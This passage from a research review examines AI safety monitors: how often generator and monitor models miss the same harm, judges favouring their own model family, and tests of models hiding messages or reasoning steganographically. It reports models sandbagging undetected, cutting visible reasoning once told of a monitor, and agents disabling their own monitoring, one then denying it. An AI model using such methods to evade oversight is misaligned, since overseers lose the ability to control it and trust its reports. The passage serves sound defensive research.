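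Their result may understate the value of using a model from a different family for a company whose models rarely fail. The probes were wrong about a fifth of the time, and at that rate even independent models share many errors by chance. In the invented example, where failures are rarer, chance adds only 0.3 percentage points to the rate of joint misses. Lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut joint misses by a quarter, from about 2.1% to 1.6%, whereas false agreement fell by less than a tenth with mass-mean probes. This assumes that correlations stay the same when failures are rare, which is hard to check. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that a safeguard that almost never fails leaves too few failures to measure a correlation.

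Adding a model from a different family also can't help if both models pass nearly everything. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested open-weight models as judges of whether chatbots' replies were psychologically safe. Phi-4 caught essentially none of the unsafe replies and Qwen3 14B caught about 2%. Although different companies made them, the two models together would still miss about 98%.

### Probes are more accurate, but no more independent

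Two models might give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. If so, reading their activations could reveal errors that can't be seen in their text. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by comparing pairs of probes with pairs of text outputs. The models tended to answer "Yes" too often, which by itself produces false agreement, so the researchers adjusted the threshold until the outputs accepted as many claims as the probes did.

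False agreement was 13.3% for the outputs and 9.1% for the mass-mean probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, which reduced the false agreement expected by chance from 9.3% to 5.4%. The part added by correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The correlation was 0.25 for outputs, 0.28 for mass-mean probes, and higher still for logistic probes.

This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that a probe and a text classifier worked well together, because Anthropic combined two different kinds of monitor, whereas Gorbett and colleagues paired probes with probes and outputs with outputs.

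### A lower bound that needs no labels

Counting shared errors normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to count some shared errors without knowing this, using pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they must both be wrong about the same one.

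In the researchers' example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. A developer without labels can count those 6 and conclude that the rate of false agreement is at least 6%. The true rate is 10%, but the developer can't detect the other 4 cases because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent.

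This bound is likely to reveal less as models improve, since a model trained to be consistent seldom contradicts itself. After the adjustment for saying "Yes" too often, the bound accounted for 30% to 78% of the false agreement between text outputs, depending on the dataset, and 5% to 77% for probes.

A company could try a similar test on two monitors by asking each, in separate runs, whether an answer is safe and whether it is harmful. If both monitors said yes to both questions, they would have made the same error. But the test would not detect the error if both monitors consistently called a harmful answer safe.

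Low confidence can also help find errors that both probes miss. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by how close either probe came to rejecting them. Of the tenth closest to rejection, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the claims both probes accepted. A company could use the same ranking to decide which unflagged answers people should check.

### Two filters checking the same dangerous action

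These experiments compare two models' answers to the same question, and neither model wrote the material. A monitor, however, judges what a generator wrote. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated in that setting, but they did not test it. The questions also concern facts and logic rather than harm.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) examined harm, though still with material the judges had not written. The test set contained 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which should be blocked. Several language models and a filter of 174 fixed text patterns judged each action.

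| Pair of filters | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Pattern filter and a Claude model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two Claude models missed the same actions almost five times as often as they would have if their misses were independent, a correlation of about 0.43. The pattern filter and the Claude model missed the same actions about as often as would be expected by chance.

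Using models from different companies made little difference. A DeepSeek model was about as correlated with the other judges as the Claude models were with each other. GPT-5.5 at first looked more independent, but it often referred an action to a human reviewer, which Yang's main count treated as a catch. When Yang counted referrals as misses, about half of GPT-5.5's apparent advantage disappeared.

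Despite its independence, the pattern filter missed 53% of a set of actions involving cloud systems and other areas that its patterns didn't cover. Adding patterns for cloud systems made the filter more accurate, but they caught nothing that a panel of three language models had missed. An attacker who knew the patterns could also avoid them, and Yang did not test attackers who adapt.

### Monitors judging answers from related models

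Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, come closer to a monitor's actual position, although they studied correctness rather than harm. Models from several open-weight families solved problems in mathematics, logic, puzzles and general knowledge. Other models, or the same ones, then judged whether each solution was correct. The researchers measured

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

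If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the answers a verifier accepts are correct, the gain from verification is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, even across families.

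Part of the cross-family advantage may come from differences in strength. One of the strongest models is stronger than most models in other families, and weaker models may make more obvious mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found this pattern in difficult mathematics, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in the answers of Claude, the weakest of the three. GPT-5 and Gemini each caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's answers than in either of the other models' answers, so GPT-5 was better at finding its own errors than Gemini's.

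In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which of the six had written each answer. Even after the analysis controlled for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each model's mistakes were, every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors.

Goel and colleagues found that the problem extends to models that resemble the judge. Nine judge models marked 39 models' written answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama had been right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, all nine judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own,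 with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

These results may not apply to harmful answers. A model that gets a medical question wrong probably lacks the knowledge to notice its error, but a generator that complies with a harmful request may still be able to recognize the harm, as *Prefix Probing* found in some cases. If the generator can recognize the harm but complies anyway, a related monitor may still catch it.

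There is little direct evidence on harm. *CAREBench* found no clear favoritism when comparing raw failure rates, but it also reports a regression on 7,489 judgments by three models, adjusted for how strict each judge was and how safe each model's answers were. The odds of a judge rejecting an answer were about 30% lower when the answer came from the judge's own model family. A judge that rejected 30% of comparable answers from other families would reject about 23% from its own.

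The regression can't separate the effect of sharing a family from the effect of being the same model, because the only same-family answers came from the judge model itself. It also doesn't show whether the answers a judge let through were harmful ones that it missed or acceptable ones that other judges wrongly rejected.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) includes a comparison between different models in the same family. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers as safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% as safe. Both judges rated 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers as safe. The comparison covered only 150 answers. If Gemini 3 Pro wrote 50 of them, the judges' ratings of it differ by only four answers.

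None of these studies measures how many of a generator's answers that people labeled harmful get past monitors from the same model family and from other families, which is what a company would most want to know.

### Why two models might miss the same thing

Some harmful content is hard to recognize. Yang estimated that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses among language models, depending on the measure of difficulty and the method of counting misses. Kohli found that difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and that of independent judges, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and models may find different content difficult.

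A shared base model is another likely cause. Kim and colleagues' results for architecture suggest this, as do the prompts in Mishra and colleagues' corpus that drew harmful answers from all three Gemma models and no others. Anthropic's monitors are themselves Claude models, so they may share some of the generator's gaps in knowledge.

Models from different companies can also learn the same mistakes because much of their training data comes from the public internet. Gorbett and colleagues tested a narrow version of this by training the two probes in each pair on separate halves of the labeled claims. The correlation fell by 0.043 for logistic probes and did not fall for mass-mean probes. Shared labeled examples therefore accounted for little of the correlation in that experiment, but the underlying models may still have learned from much of the same text.

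Labels in moderation define what counts as harmful. If the generator and monitor are both trained under the same written policy, and it omits a kind of harm, both may miss it. Wrong labels in a test can also make the models' errors look more correlated than they are, because two models that judge a mislabeled item correctly are both scored as making the same error.

A company can address some of these causes by using different data or a separately written policy. Adding monitors that share a cause has limited value. *SAGE* (2026), a design for layered safeguards, expresses this limit mathematically. If a single fault could disable every layer in 1% of cases, adding layers cannot guarantee a joint-miss rate below 1%. Shared infrastructure can cause such a fault, as when Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for its contractors' traffic.

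The last cause of shared mistakes is the prompt, because an exchange classifier reads the same text that got the generator to comply. A disguise that works on one may therefore work on the other. The general-knowledge and logic tests described above contained no jailbreaks, so the correlations they measured may be lower than those a company would see under attack.

Hiding the prompt from the monitor would remove this cause, but the monitor would lose useful evidence. When Tasawong and colleagues hid the prompts from Llama Guard, the share of harmful answers that it passed after flagging the prompt rose from 16% to 26%. Suppose those were a monitor's miss rates, and the generator complied with 3% of harmful requests. If the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.3 when the monitor could see the prompt, hiding it would make both models fail together less often only if the correlation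 fell below about 0.21.

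## Tests of whether models can hide content in their outputs

Besides missing the same harm as its monitor by accident, a generator might deliberately get content past the monitor by hiding it in ordinary-looking text, a technique called steganography. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) count 148 methods of hiding messages in text and 60 ways to counter them in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*.

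In steganography, the generator itself would hide content from the monitor, possibly without the user's knowledge. The intended reader could be another AI agent, or the same model when it later rereads its notes or reasoning. In Anthropic's jailbreak tests, by contrast, the user asked the model to disguise its answers and knew how to read them.

Hidden messages are mainly a risk for output monitors, because the generator chooses every word of its answer and none of the user's prompt. A user can hide a message in a prompt too, but usually has to explain the code to the generator, and an input filter can read the explanation. Two copies of one model have had the same training, so they might not need an explanation. Input filters face the same problem when an output monitor misses a hidden message and the output comes back as input, such as when an agent opens a file that another agent wrote.

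### How much an answer could hide

Writers often have several equally good ways to word something. If a model chooses among k equally good wordings n times, its choices can carry

n × log₂(k) bits.

Forty choices between two wordings can carry 40 bits, enough for five characters of 8 bits each.

The capacity is lower if one wording is more common. Suppose people use one of two wordings nine times in ten. A model that used each half the time would stand out. If it kept to the normal frequencies, each choice could carry at most about 0.47 bits, and 40 choices about 19 bits.

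Five characters could hold a short password but not instructions for making a weapon. An agent that works for hours has room for much more. If it made 10,000 two-way choices in a day, those choices could encode 1,250 characters, or about a long paragraph. But the model would have to keep track of the message while writing something sensible.

### Hiding a short message

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested whether models can hide content in their outputs by giving 28 models a harmless question, a series of numbers and a scheme for hiding digits. The models had to answer the question naturally and hide the series in the answer. Karpov switched off their private reasoning where possible, so they couldn't plan the answer first.

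Many models failed almost completely. These three did best:

| Model | All 4 digits correct | All 8 digits correct | Average share of numbers correct, 16 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54% | 54% | 29% |
| Grok Code Fast | 37% | 23% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 24% | 35% | 24% |

A model would get four digits right by chance about once in 100,000 trials. When the series had 16 or more digits, models almost never hid all of it.

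Eight random digits carry about 27 bits, or roughly three characters, but the models hid less information than that because each series followed a regular pattern, such as 12, 15, 18, 21. In a later version of *NEST* that covers 34 models, Opus 4.5 hid a series of eight one-digit numbers correctly every time. Average accuracy across all lengths rose from 43% for Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5. The newest models named in the results are about a year old, so current models may do better.

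Models can apparently hide short messages when given a scheme for doing so. *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompted models reached up to 65% accuracy on 24-bit messages, and that most messages escaped detection. Open-weight models trained to do this reached up to 60% on messages of only 4 bits. The researchers think trained models might manage longer messages without explicitly agreeing on a code.

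Training can make hidden messages much more reliable. *StegoBench* fine-tuned models on 18 known hiding schemes. On the two that worked best, both based on local word choices, models got between 0.2% and 3.2% of the hidden bits wrong. If errors were independent, a 40-bit message would arrive intact about 92% of the time at the lower rate and 27% at the higher one. Schemes that depend on a text's structure were far less reliable. Small models often did as well as large ones, so a developer can't assume that a small model lacks this ability.

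A company has little reason to teach its generator steganography, but it might do so by accident. *Steganography in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that secret signaling between models can arise indirectly from training pressure. If a company rewards a generator for avoiding its monitor's flags, the generator could earn the same reward by learning to stop writing harmful content or by learning to write it in a form that the monitor doesn't recognize.

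### Hiding reasoning

A model can hide a message it already has more easily than it can work something out in secret. Models often have to write out intermediate steps to solve a hard problem, and a monitor can read those steps. A model that could hide them could plan harmful actions while appearing to discuss something else.

Karpov found no sign that models can hide reasoning in their outputs. In 83 trials, none of the tested models from Google, OpenAI and xAI solved a hidden math problem through steps concealed in an answer to another question. GPT-5.2 gave two correct answers, but its hidden text didn't work, so it probably solved the problems without written steps. In the later version of the study, models did better when they printed meaningless filler before answering than when they tried to hide their reasoning. Karpov also cites a 2025 test by Zolkowski and colleagues, who asked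 models to reason in code about a toy maze and found evidence against the ability.

OpenAI ran a harder test on newer models before releasing GPT-6 Astra. Each model worked on a software task while secretly solving a math problem, and had to hide the numerical answer in its code. OpenAI chose problems that Astra needs at least 1,000 tokens to solve. GPT-5.6 Sol failed almost every attempt at some problems that it could usually solve without the software task. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions detected the secret math every time. However, OpenAI had instructed the monitor to look for irrelevant math. On real traffic, OpenAI wouldn't know what kind of secret task the monitor should look for.

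Both models could hide a finished message. In another test, each secretly included the same confidential figures in a conference recap. Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol chose subtler places. As a result, a monitor that saw only the models' actions caught Astra more often. OpenAI attributes the difference to Astra being worse at hiding the figures, and did not find that it was less intent on hiding them.

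OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning in ordinary text. There appears to be no publicly known case of a model using steganography against a monitor outside a test. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, reproduce some strangely worded reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model, but they can't tell whether it was a code or a harmless quirk. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because good steganography would look like ordinary text.

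### Evading a monitor without hidden messages

Models have easier ways to keep a monitor from noticing something, such as writing less. OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning much better than earlier models do. When OpenAI gave models arbitrary rules for their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra followed them in 60.9% of cases where the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight falling on a desk, then answered correctly.

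Astra can also do more than Sol without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated Astra's limit as competition math problems rated at about 31 minutes of work, compared with less than 4 minutes for Sol, but warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and used a monitor that read only its reasoning. When OpenAI didn't mention monitoring, the monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, without asking it to evade detection, Astra wrote much less reasoning, sometimes none, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught them all.

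Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch, because an intentional error looks like an accidental one. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that searched Astra's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance caught fewer than 11% of its intentional errors, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which had the full record, caught almost none from either model. An output monitor that looks for harmful content would do no better, because a wrong answer to an exam question contains nothing harmful.

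In most of these tests, OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor, so the results measure ability more than inclination. GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, according to the system card reviewed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that, outside tests, OpenAI agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one later denied it. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI hasn't determined whether the agents were evading oversight or following instructions too eagerly.

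### Detecting a hidden message by its effects

Traditional detectors compare a suspicious text with ordinary text. Anwar and colleagues point out that this doesn't work well for a model's reasoning, because nobody has a collection of it that is known to contain no hidden messages. They instead measure who benefits from reading the text. One reader, the receiver, knows the code. Another reader of similar ability, the sentinel, doesn't. Both attempt a task with and without the text, and the researchers calculate

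steganographic gap = 1 − (sentinel's gain from the text) / (receiver's gain from the text).

A gap of 0 means the text helps both readers equally. A gap of 1 means it helps only the receiver.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model to use code words in its reasoning while it tracked a series of coin flips. Reading this reasoning raised the model's own accuracy by 52 percentage points. A model that had learned part of the code gained 37 points from the same text, so the gap, or the share of the 52-point gain it missed, was 0.29 (1 − 37/52). For a model that had learned none of the code, the gap was 0.92, which means it gained only about 4 points.

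Sentinels that reasoned for longer deciphered a simpler code more often. This suggests reasoning may help a monitor more against hidden messages than it helped the guard models in Na's tests, where the harm was usually explicit.

A monitor related to the generator may also be better at reading hidden content. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write in a cipher, monitors based on GPT-4.1 got more from the text than those based on GPT-5. Related models may share tendencies that help them read each other's codes, although GPT-5's stricter safeguards could also explain the result. A company might then face a trade-off, because related models are also somewhat more likely to make the same mistakes.

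A company using this method has to guess what a hidden message is for. In another experiment, researchers scrambled the words in some reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap was near zero when readers had to solve math problems but large when they had to find remarks about being tested. The method would also miss a message whose effects came only later.

Some limits may apply to any filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball et al., 2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters weaker than the model they guard face computational barriers whether they screen prompts or answers.

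### Defences and their costs

A company could have a second model reword every text before anyone uses it, as Roger and Greenblatt proposed in 2023. This replaces the first model's wording and should destroy any message hidden in it. But Anwar and colleagues note that some hiding schemes survive rewording.

They got better results by training a 3-billion-parameter model specifically to close the gap in the coin-flip task. It reworded the text so that the sentinel could use it almost as well as the receiver, in effect translating the code into a message a monitor could read. A paraphraser trained without this goal helped the sentinel much less. However, the task was very simple, and the researchers were working with a model they already knew was using a code.

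Rewording takes a lot of compute because the second model has to write every answer again. It also delays the reply and can introduce mistakes. It suits ordinary prose better than code or exact figures, where a small change can make the result wrong. In OpenAI's math test, the models had to hide their answers in code.

Probes could avoid these problems because they leave the generator's text unchanged. A generator presumably has to represent a message internally to hide it, and a probe might detect that representation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring. A company would need examples of hidden messages to train probes to detect them. None of the tests described here measured how well probes detect steganography.

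Restricting the form of a model's output puts a firm limit on how much the model can hide in it. An agent that can reply only "yes" or "no" conveys at most one bit per reply. A form with ten fields and four options in each can carry at most 20 bits, including the information it is supposed to carry. This could work for messages between agents, but a chatbot that could only fill in forms would be of little use to most people.
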